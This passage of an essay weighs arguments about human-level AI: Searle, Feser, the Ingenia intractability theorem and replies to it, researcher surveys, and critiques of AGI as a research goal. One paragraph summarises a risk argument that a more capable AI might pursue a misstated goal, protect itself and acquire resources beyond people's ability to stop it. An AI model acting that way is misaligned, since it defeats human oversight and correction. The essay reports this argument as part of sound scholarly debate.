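Dreyfus had a stronger argument when he said that networks can settle on the wrong pattern. The network that misread a taped stop sign as a speed limit sign made the kind of mistake he had in mind. But engineers can reduce such mistakes by using more varied data, and Dreyfus never showed that they must eventually reach a limit in doing so.

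### Searle's room

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that a program could behave exactly like a person. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asked whether the machine running it would understand anything.

Searle disputed some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about short stories understood those stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer no, though the story doesn't say so. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes other characters out. The rules are so good that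 his answers look like those of a native speaker. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, without knowing that the story is about a hamburger.

Searle drew a general argument from this. A program operates on symbols according to their form alone, which he called syntax. Thoughts also have meaning, or semantics, because they are about things such as hamburgers or the weather. The man in the room has the complete syntax but doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. So running a program can't be enough to produce a mind.

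It makes no difference whether a programmer wrote the rules or training set the weights. The man could work out a language model's replies with pencil and paper. At one multiplication a second, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 would take him more than two thousand years for each token, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one part of the room, like a single region of a brain, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rule book and the notes. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply, such as the philosopher David Cole, counter that if the man's head now holds everything needed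 to converse in Chinese, it may hold a second mind whose knowledge he can't reach. Asking him in English whether he understands Chinese wouldn't settle whether that second mind does.

Others thought that the Chinese room lacked contact with the world. In the robot reply, a computer controls a body with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot's head. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and the characters he hands back work the motors, but he doesn't know that either is happening. He also thought that the reply conceded that handling symbols isn't enough alone. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks the program is enough, but it doesn't refute the robot reply. Searle is again only one part of the system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole robot fails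 to understand.

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. Neither the experiment nor the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands, settles whether anything in the system does. Much depends on what kind of thing understanding is. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, as Searle said, but a computer that simulates an adding machine really does add. Searle is right if understanding is like rain, but not if it is like addition, because then the simulation is as good as the original.

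Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and held that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers, whatever those turn out to be. He also stipulated that the room answers every question correctly, so his conclusion gives no reason to expect that a machine will fail at any task. The conclusion hardly matters to someone who, like Nilsson, wants to know how many jobs a machine can do, though it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the machine has a mind.

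### Feser's conjurors

Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, extends Searle's point from understanding to intelligence itself. Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, was answering four academics who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. He thinks this is like defining gold as a yellow metal. A miner can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too.

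Feser thinks a proper definition of intelligence would give its essence, which he takes to be the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and infer further propositions from those. Skill at mathematics, language and science normally comes from these capacities, but immaturity or brain damage can block it. Something without these capacities might also show nearly the same skills, much as heavy water is clear and liquid without being ordinary water.

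Feser's main argument is an analogy with stage magic. The conjurors Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion, which can't produce magic. However good the trick is, we therefore know that it isn't magic, and we don't treat magic as a hypothesis to be weighed. Feser says we likewise know that AI only simulates intelligence, because it responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The letters l-o-v-e usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters can produce sensible text. It makes mistakes when the letters and the concept don't go together. More data may fix these mistakes, but he thinks that this only makes the trick more convincing.

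Feser's analogy between AI and sleight of hand assumes what he needs to show. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic because we know what conjurors do and how far it falls short of magic. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a brain produces meaning. Neurons respond to voltages and chemicals, and as far as anyone can tell, no single neuron responds to the meaning of a word. If responding only to physical properties rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain as well. Feser answers that the human intellect is not wholly material, but anyone who rejects that answer has little reason to accept his argument.

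Feser doesn't name any task that a machine will never manage. Models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which looks very much like reasoning from one proposition to another. On his account, this is a simulation of reasoning, and it would remain one even if machines did all of mathematics. A machine's proof would be just as valid as a human's, and people could build on it in the same way.

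### A theorem against learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that machine learning could not, in a realistic amount of time, find a program that behaves like a person. They are willing to assume that human cognition is a form of computation, which Dreyfus and Searle both rejected, so they accept that such a program exists in principle.

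They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, free of error and bias, and can use any method of learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, and another string describes the behaviour. The examples come from a distribution, 𝒟, which determines how often each pair turns up. Her computer has limited memory, so her program can be at most K digits long. She has to find an algorithm A of that size that satisfies:

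$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The left-hand side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like in a situation drawn from 𝒟. The fraction is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) has to be at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that a situation takes n = 100 digits to describe, that 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, and that the margin is 1/100². Random choice then succeeds about 0.39 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's algorithm has to succeed about 0.40 per cent of the time. Her method for finding such an algorithm only has to work with a probability, δ(n), that is also at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

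Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia Theorem states that it is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ, a typical number of steps for methods that try every possibility, is about 10³⁰.

They prove the theorem by reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. The data in Perfect-vs-Chance are strings of n digits, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some fast program of at most k digits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Although the two cases are far apart, Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs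 and Partial MCSP*, proved a result that implies that telling them apart is intractable.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone gives her the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and sets K equal to k. She tests the algorithm her method produces on fresh examples. Since the method may fail on any one attempt, she repeats this many times and keeps the best result. One of her algorithms will almost certainly do better than random guessing if a perfect program exists, and none will if it doesn't. Either way, she quickly learns whether a perfect program exists, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she can't have a fast method.

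If this applied to real engineers, it would limit what they could build. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual tests but fails in an enormous number of situations. They extend this to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each of these also deals with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build the capacities separately and then combine them, since that would be a fast way of building the whole, which their argument rules out. To anyone impressed by a current system they reply that "you are not testing it critically enough". They want cognitive scientists to stop trying to build minds and instead use computation to work out which theories of the mind are possible.

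### How structure helps a learner

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails at the step where Dr Ingenia is given the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance. Her method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but these strings and their labels can come from almost any source, and nothing in the proof shows that they resemble anything a person does. A method could work perfectly on human behaviour and be useless on these strings, so the proof does not reach a contradiction.

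Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that nobody has proved AI-by-Learning is hard when 𝒟 stands for human behaviour. The proof works if 𝒟 can be anything, but then it concerns learning arbitrary functions from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn.

He also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. If we replace situations with photographs and behaviours with labels such as "cat", the same reasoning implies that learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable. Neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. The reasoning also implies that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a given level.

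A small example shows what the proof leaves out. A lamp has four switches, and an unknown rule decides when it is on. The switches can be set in 16 ways, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. A learner tries four settings and notes the result each time. If the rule could be anything, 4,096 rules still fit the results. For each of the 12 untried settings, exactly half of those rules turn the lamp on, so the learner can only guess.

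But suppose the learner knows that some of the switches are connected and that the lamp is on when an odd number of the connected ones are up. Write a₁ = 1 if switch 1 is connected and a₁ = 0 if it isn't, and so on for the others. Each trial then gives an equation, in which an odd total counts as 1 and an even total as 0:

| Switches up | Lamp | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | on | a₁ + a₂ = 1 |
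| 2 and 3 | on | a₂ + a₃ = 1 |
| 3 and 4 | off | a₃ + a₄ = 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | off | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 |

The first and last equations differ only by a₃, and their totals differ, so a₃ must be 1. The second equation then gives a₂ = 0, the first gives a₁ = 1 and the third gives a₄ = 1. Switches 1, 3 and 4 are connected, and the learner can now predict all 12 untried settings. If there were 100 switches and the rule could be anything, a learner would have to try about 10³⁰ settings, but 100 well-chosen trials are enough for this kind of rule. A computer can then solve the equations in about a million steps.

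The learner succeeded because it started with the right inductive bias, an assumption about the kind of rule it was looking for. Convolutional layers build such a bias into a neural network. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a suitable bias could exploit. For example, nearly all the moves people make in chess are legal. Nobody knows whether some bias makes all of human behaviour learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one does. He argues that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out such a bias.

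Children give us reason to think that such a bias exists, because they learn to behave like people within about twenty years, from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia is allowed. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with what evolution has provided, but that is itself an inductive bias. They would then have to show that engineers can't find one that works as well, which their theorem doesn't address.

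When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's data, it computes an odd-or-even rule like the one for the switches. He points out that a rule that fits is easy to find by solving equations. The difficulty in his result comes from discovering whether a much shorter program would do the same job. With 100 switches, it takes 100 digits to record which ones are connected. If they happen to follow a pattern, such as every third switch, a shorter description will do, but the pattern may be very hard to spot. Dr Ingenia has trouble with these data only because K is too small for the full list, and with somewhat more memory she could predict every label. Some problems do stay hard without a tight limit on memory, if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, but people don't compute cryptographic functions in their heads.

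### What the authors can answer

Guerzhoy considers several ways to repair the proof. Van Rooij has stressed that 𝒟 isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate examples from it quickly. That excludes very little, since a computer can also generate gibberish quickly. A better defence would start from the generality of human thought. If people can carry out any procedure someone explains to them, records of their behaviour will include the results of procedures that no learner could work out from examples. But people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper for anything long. Each step may be easy to learn if the data include what they write down. Without those notes, the problem may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no person can predict the messages of someone who enciphers them with a secret random key, so a machine's failure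 to do so isn't a defect.

In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem as an established result and add that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They don't answer the objection about 𝒟.

Language models provide a rough practical check on the theorem. Writing is a kind of behaviour, in which the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word. Llama 3 chooses among roughly 128,000 tokens, so a random choice would match the writer's less than once in 100,000 attempts. Language models do far better than this, which is hard to reconcile with the low bar in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in "trivially simple situations", but several thousand words of a novel or a legal contract are hardly trivial. No single model can refute a theorem about how difficulty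 grows as n increases without limit. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show at what size learning becomes impractical, and the situations that people deal with are finite.

### The assumption behind the theorem

Like most claims of intractability, this one rests on an unproved assumption. Hirahara proved that his problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Because both the reduction and the learner use random numbers, the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that no fast method exists even with random numbers.

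The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect this assumption. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but they still take more steps than any fixed power of n, so they don't make the problem tractable. Hirahara mentions the hypothesis only when he describes earlier work. P versus NP is still open, and the Ingenia Theorem is still valid as mathematics.

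The word "intractable" now tells us less about the resources a problem requires. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up must take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but NP-hardness alone never implied that. Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to draw that conclusion. A method that took 2 to the power √n steps would still count as intractable, yet with n at 100 it would finish in about a thousand steps. Nobody has found such a method for Dr Ingenia's problem, but the most common reason for ruling one out is gone. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't establish the larger claim either, as Guerzhoy shows with logic puzzles of the same family. The general problem is NP-hard when each condition in the puzzle offers three alternatives, but when each offers only two, ruling out one forces the other, and a computer can follow the consequences quickly. Showing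 that a particular puzzle is hard requires examining that puzzle, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for human behaviour.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines whose goal is to match what people do. AlphaZero played moves at Go that no person would have chosen. A model that searches for a new mathematical proof gets its reward when a program accepts the proof, whether or not a mathematician would have written it that way. The theorem would be evidence against the feasibility of Michie's human-type machine and of psychologists' hopes to use language models in place of human volunteers, but it would matter much less for a machine that does the same work in its own way.

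## The case against making human-level AI the aim

Van Rooij and colleagues think nobody can succeed in building minds, so they want cognitive scientists to stop trying. Other critics want AI researchers to drop the aim even if it is achievable. Some think it is a poor guide to research, and others worry that achieving it would harm people's jobs or safety.

### Do AI researchers have this aim?

By 2023 some leading AI companies had become more explicit that their ultimate goal was AGI (*Towards best practices in AGI safety*, 2023), but that doesn't mean the whole field shares it. The linguist Emily Bender doubts that the field has ever had a single subject, let alone a single aim. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the Dartmouth organisers needed a label for the assorted problems they wanted to work on, one that would appeal to a funder and distinguish them from the neighbouring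 field of cybernetics. People now use the same label for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. A team can do any of these well without caring whether anyone achieves human-level AI.

The best-known figures on what researchers want come from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. For a report published in March 2025, 475 people from its community responded (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds were mainly affiliated with academia and 19 per cent with corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

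Seventy-seven per cent of respondents gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23 per cent preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI". Seventy-six per cent also thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

These figures are weaker evidence against pursuing AGI than people sometimes suggest. The 77 per cent figure comes from a choice between two things that many researchers want, and someone who hopes to build AGI but insists on doing it safely would probably have chosen the acceptable risk. The 76 per cent figure is about scaling, and a researcher who expects scaling to fail may be trying to reach human-level AI by another route, as LeCun is. Respondents could also skip subjects, so the percentages may describe fewer than 475 people. The little over half who chose to answer questions about reasoning don't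 seem to have given up on the human standard, since 47 per cent of them called a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 42 per cent called it valuable.

Respondents also took the survey before the results of 2026, when AI had not yet settled any of the famous open problems in mathematics. Some of them would presumably rate current methods more highly now.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, with 4,260 respondents. It appeared a year after AAAI's, but the answers date from June and July 2024, so it doesn't show what researchers think today either. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, and researchers can expect AGI without aiming for it. Still, those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely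 to want AI development to go as fast as possible.

There is a serious argument for putting acceptable risk first. The chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI's report, chaired by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and a machine more capable than people might pursue a badly stated goal just as literally. It would also have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal, and people might be unable to stop it. This objection concerns machines that go beyond human level, so it counts against the aim only if nobody could hold a machine at that level. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, only about 3 per cent named existential risk.

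### Imitating people and imitating birds

The complaint that the aim is bad for science predates all of these surveys. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford asked the field to give up Turing's imitation game, even as a distant inspiration.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought the game was badly designed as an experiment. The machine passes if the judge fails to find a difference between it and a person, but the judge may fail because there is no difference or because he asked the wrong questions. The game also gives no credit for partial success. A machine that seems wrong in a tenth of what it says will nearly always lose, so researchers can't use the game to tell whether they are getting closer. It rewards trickery too. The winning program in the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected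 it at the speed of a human typist. Some judges in the same competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

Hayes and Ford also objected to imitation itself. A dog would lose the imitation game at once, though dogs plainly have some sort of cognition, and a car with a dog's abilities might be worth having. They expected a science of cognition to start with what human thought has in common with other kinds, but trying to pass for human requires concentrating on what is peculiar to humans.

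Hayes and Ford took aviation as their model. For centuries people tried to fly by copying birds, with flapping wings, feathers and sometimes a beak. Hayes and Ford think this made sense when nobody knew how birds flew, because copying as much of the bird as possible was a way to find out which parts mattered. But the technology advanced quickly only after inventors gave up imitation and worked on separate problems with clear measures of success. The Wright brothers dealt with power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control one at a time, using box kites and launch catapults, which have no counterpart in nature. Experimenters discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by working with artificial wings. People who already know the shape can recognise it in a gull, but a real wing is too complicated and flexible for them to have discovered it there.

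This is a good argument against Michie's human-type machine, but a weaker one against human-level AI defined by what a machine can do. Nilsson wanted a machine that could wash dishes, and he did not require it to pass as a human dishwasher. Hayes and Ford had another complaint that does apply to his version. They thought that critics called expert systems (programs built from specialists' hand-written rules) "brittle" only because of Turing's influence, since nobody blames any other machine for doing just the job it was made for. But rewriting programs is expensive, so the engineers who would have had to rewrite Watson for each new trade had a reason to want generality that had nothing to do with Turing.

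The history since 1995 doesn't fit the comparison with flight very well. Developers made the most general programs so far by training them to predict what people write, which is more like copying birds than like what the Wrights did. Hayes and Ford could reply that the developers used human writing as a source of knowledge, then added training that rewards a correct proof whether or not a person would have written it that way. That is fair, but imitation still turned out to be a very good way to start, even decades after Turing proposed his test.

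### Six traps

Few researchers now want to build a machine that fools a judge, but critics make a similar complaint about AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the Illusion of Consensus, in which people use the same term for different goals without noticing. A newspaper can report that two companies are racing to build AGI when one wants a machine that does office work and the other wants one that learns like a child. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to disagreement itself. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but many of them say so openly and treat it as a disagreement about values.

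Critics use the label "Supercharging Bad Science" for the problems that vague concepts cause in experiments. In one of their examples, researchers said a model showed signs of "imagination" because it could link objects with their visual context, without considering whether this ability corresponded to human imagination. When a concept is that vague, nearly any result can count as progress towards it. A researcher can also explore the data, find something interesting and then present it as the hypothesis under test all along.

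The trap of Presuming Value-Neutrality is treating a judgement about what matters as a purely technical question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite proposals for universal intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's, whose formula gives complicated environments very little weight. Looking after a sick child involves a very complicated environment, so skill at it adds almost nothing to the score. Choosing this weighting is a judgement about which abilities deserve credit, even if there are good mathematical reasons for it.

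In a Goal Lottery, a goal wins through luck or incentives rather than merit. OpenAI's charter is one of their examples, because they see no good scientific or social reason to put economic value first. Another is pursuing top benchmark scores, which brings money and reputation even when the scores poorly predict how a model performs in use. Many researchers see something like this happening. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 90 per cent of those who answered the relevant question in AAAI's survey thought the gap between public perceptions and reality was holding research back. Of these, 74 per cent said hype was driving the direction of research.

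Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which they call a bubble. Hayes and Ford had called expert systems hugely successful and blamed Turing's dream for the field failing to appreciate them. So critics of the aim disagree about what the field would have done without it.

Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for a shortcut that someone has to fix later. A developer who calls a tool general puts off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings that researchers give to generality. People use "general" both for a program that already performs a thousand fixed tasks and for one that performs none yet but can learn whichever task you choose. A hospital that buys either program still has to find out whether it can read a patient's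 chart.

Normalized Exclusion is the habit of setting goals without most of the disciplines and communities that have a stake in them. The influence of a few companies is an obvious example. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, a majority of researchers thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

These are real faults, but most of them would persist even if everyone stopped talking about AGI. Researchers in vision and translation competed for benchmark scores when hardly any of them mentioned human-level AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that the goal makes the problems worse, which is plausible but hard to measure. They recommend replacing the single grand goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field does need a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at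 least as vague as AGI, and people who agreed on it could still want completely different things.

### Replacing people or extending them

Hayes and Ford asked why anyone would want an artificial human when there are already plenty of real ones. They preferred machines that amplify people's minds as hydraulic power amplifies their muscles. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made an economic case for such machines in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*.

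Suppose a clerk produces work worth £200 a day and a machine can do identical work for £50. The clerk can't get much more than £50, because the employer can use the machine instead. Now suppose the machine is useless by itself but enables the clerk to produce work worth £400 a day. The employer needs both, so the clerk can bargain for a share of the extra £200. Both machines may make the country richer, but the first takes away the clerk's bargaining power, and Brynjolfsson expects workers like her to lose political power too. He calls this a trap because the people who lose would no longer have the means to change it.

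He also thinks that copying what people already do has less to offer than doing new things. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated everything that people did at the time, such as weaving, making pots and herding animals, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and free time but no vaccines or telephones. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from goods and services that nobody could provide before.

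Brynjolfsson thinks too many people have a reason to automate. Engineers admire Turing's goal, employers want to save on wages, and the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Definitions of human-level AI based on employment also encourage automation, because a machine scores well on Nilsson's test by doing jobs that people already do.

Several institutions have also favoured AI that extends people's abilities. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center urges researchers and funders to turn away from centralised, autonomous general intelligence and towards technology that helps people cooperate. Its examples of success include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, IBM's Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, says that if AGI implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence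 instead.

However, it is hard to build machines that help workers without also building machines that can replace them. A model that can draft a contract may let a lawyer take on twice as many clients, or it may let the clients do without the lawyer. The outcome depends on prices, professional rules and how much people trust the model, and the laboratory that trained it controls little of that. Brynjolfsson's point about taxes fits this better than his point about Turing, because governments can change the incentives even if engineers still admire the same goal. People also sometimes want machines to replace human work. Brooks's robot that could lift and dress frail adults would be most useful where there aren't enough carers.

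### Is there a human level to reach?

LeCun has long rejected the idea, suggested by the term "human-level", that people have a general intelligence that a machine could match. He considers human intelligence highly specialised, and thinks it seems general to us because we can't imagine most of the problems we are unable to solve.

He has made the point with a counting argument about vision, and a simplified version of it goes as follows. Treat a visual task as a yes-or-no judgement about a set of signals, each of which is either on or off. The signals work like the switches that controlled the lamp, so for n of them the number of possible rules for answering yes or no is:

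$$2^{2^{n}}$$

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If 100 bits are enough to describe each one, then 10¹⁶ bits describe the whole brain, and there are at most 2 to the power 10¹⁶ different brains. With only 54 signals, there are 2 to the power 2⁵⁴ possible rules, and 2⁵⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, so the rules already outnumber the possible brains. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Even if every possible brain followed a different rule, brains could follow only a tiny fraction of the rules for that many signals.

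Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, agrees that people are far from fully general, noting that we would be hopeless at navigating a maze with hundreds of dimensions. But he hasn't given up the aim. He treats generality as a matter of degree and sees no reason for machines to stop at the human level.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can do everything, but people have learned to do many things evolution never prepared them for, including chess. The counting argument is also less damaging than it looks, because nearly all of the rules it counts are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

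LeCun's objection shows that human level is not a natural landmark, but an arbitrary standard can still be useful. Horsepower is arbitrary too, yet it was a sensible unit for someone deciding whether to buy a steam engine, because horses were doing the work at the time. People are doing the work now, so it matters whether a machine can do what they do. But power is a single quantity, whereas people have many abilities. A machine may be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at tying shoelaces, and it may never reach human level at everything at once.

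### Institutions and the pace of change

Much of the appeal of human-level AI comes from its expected benefits, such as cures for diseases and very rapid economic growth. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society, but they think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than the machines' capabilities will. By contrast, they say, many chief executives of AI companies believe superintelligence will remove such limits and compress a century of progress into a few years.

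In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new systems slowly, however capable the systems are.

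Simple arithmetic shows how much a slow step can matter. If a machine speeds up a share p of a process by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for laboratory research and eight for trials and approval. A machine that did the research ten times faster would cut the total to 8.2 years, and an infinitely fast one would cut it to eight. A regulator who found a safe way to shorten the trials by three years would get the drug to patients sooner than any possible improvement in the machine.

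Human-level AI might shorten the eight years. A machine that could do everything people do could also design better trials, recruit the patients and write the application. It might even predict side effects without waiting for them. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out large surprises of this kind, and their new research organisation will study the prospect of AI that improves itself. But regulators would still have to decide whether to trust a machine's predictions, and patients would still have to agree to take the drug. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. If they are right, governments and funders have plenty to do regardless of when or whether human-level AI arrives.

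### In defence of a distant goal

Defenders of the aim can accept much of this criticism, including that the Turing test was a bad experiment and that people use "AGI" loosely, and still think the field does better with the aim than without it.

A distant goal gives researchers a reason to connect their work. The transformer was first developed for translating languages. Someone who wants a machine that can do everything has an excellent reason to try the same design on photographs, sounds and the joints of a robot, while someone who only wants better translation has no particular reason to. The Dartmouth proposal put language, neural networks and abstraction under one heading for the same sort of reason, even if Bender is right that the heading was also a sales pitch. But a field with one goal risks settling on one method as well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right to bring up the neglect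 of neural networks, which survived because a few people kept working on them while they were out of favour.

Another reason is that people are the only working example of general intelligence, at least by the more demanding definitions. Hayes and Ford granted that copying the only known example is sensible when one's ignorance is "almost total", but they thought AI had passed that stage by 1995. This looks too optimistic. Aeronautical engineers can calculate a wing's lift before they build it, but nobody can calculate from a machine's design how intelligent it will be. Legg and Hutter's formula, which comes as close as anything to a general theory, depends on a quantity that no program can compute. Until someone develops a better theory, researchers will go on comparing machines with people, sometimes in specific ways. DARPA, for example, modelled its tests for artificial infants on experiments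 with real ones.

An aim can also be useful without being precise. Health is a vague idea and, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, it involves value judgements just as intelligence does, but nobody thinks doctors should stop aiming at it. Doctors pursue it through specific tasks, such as lowering a patient's blood pressure or setting a broken leg, and they can tell whether they have succeeded. Human-level AI can guide research in the same way if researchers can identify parts of it that they know how to check. Sloman's film scripts and Brooks's four abilities of children are attempts to do this, and unlike the imitation game they allow for partial success. Some of the parts would also be valuable on their own. A robot with the dexterity of a six-year-old could help a frail person get dressed, even if it never learned to converse.

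## Can machines match a child's perception and learn from a child's experience?

Brooks's goals for a child-level machine start with a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects. Researchers can now compare machines with children on some such abilities, though mostly with school-age children. But a model that answers questions about pictures has trained on far more text and photographs than any child encounters, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a machine could learn from what a child sees and hears. Researchers have studied that separately by training networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads.

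### Children's tests for machines

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) made perhaps the most direct comparison in *LEVANTE-bench*. They took six tasks from LEVANTE, a project that gives the same tests to children in several countries, and gave them to 22 vision-language models, which are language models that also take pictures as input. For comparison, they used LEVANTE results from 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany.

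All six tasks are multiple choice. In two, the child picks the picture that matches a word or a sentence. The mathematics task runs from recognising numbers to fractions. In matrix reasoning, the child finds the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In mental rotation, the child sees a shape and decides which of two others is the same shape rotated and which is its mirror image. The last task consists of stories about what people believe and feel, including false beliefs.

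The children did not all answer the same questions, because the software chose harder or easier ones to suit each child. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question, using this formula for the probability of a correct answer:

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

A child whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has an even chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has a 73 per cent chance. The full version also allows for lucky guesses. With estimates of ability and difficulty, the researchers could predict how children would have done on questions they never saw, and compare that with how the models did.

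The larger models did well at vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question right in the part of the analysis that compared question difficulty. But all 22 models scored close to chance on mental rotation, and even the best struggled with matrix reasoning. Developers had specially trained three further models to reason about space, but in a preliminary study these scored 59 per cent on mental rotation, a score a model can get just by favouring one position in the list of answers.

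Tan and colleagues also compared wrong answers. Two learners can have the same score and make quite different mistakes, so for each question they measured how far the model's spread of answers was from the children's:

$$D = \sum_i d_i \ln\frac{d_i}{m_i}$$

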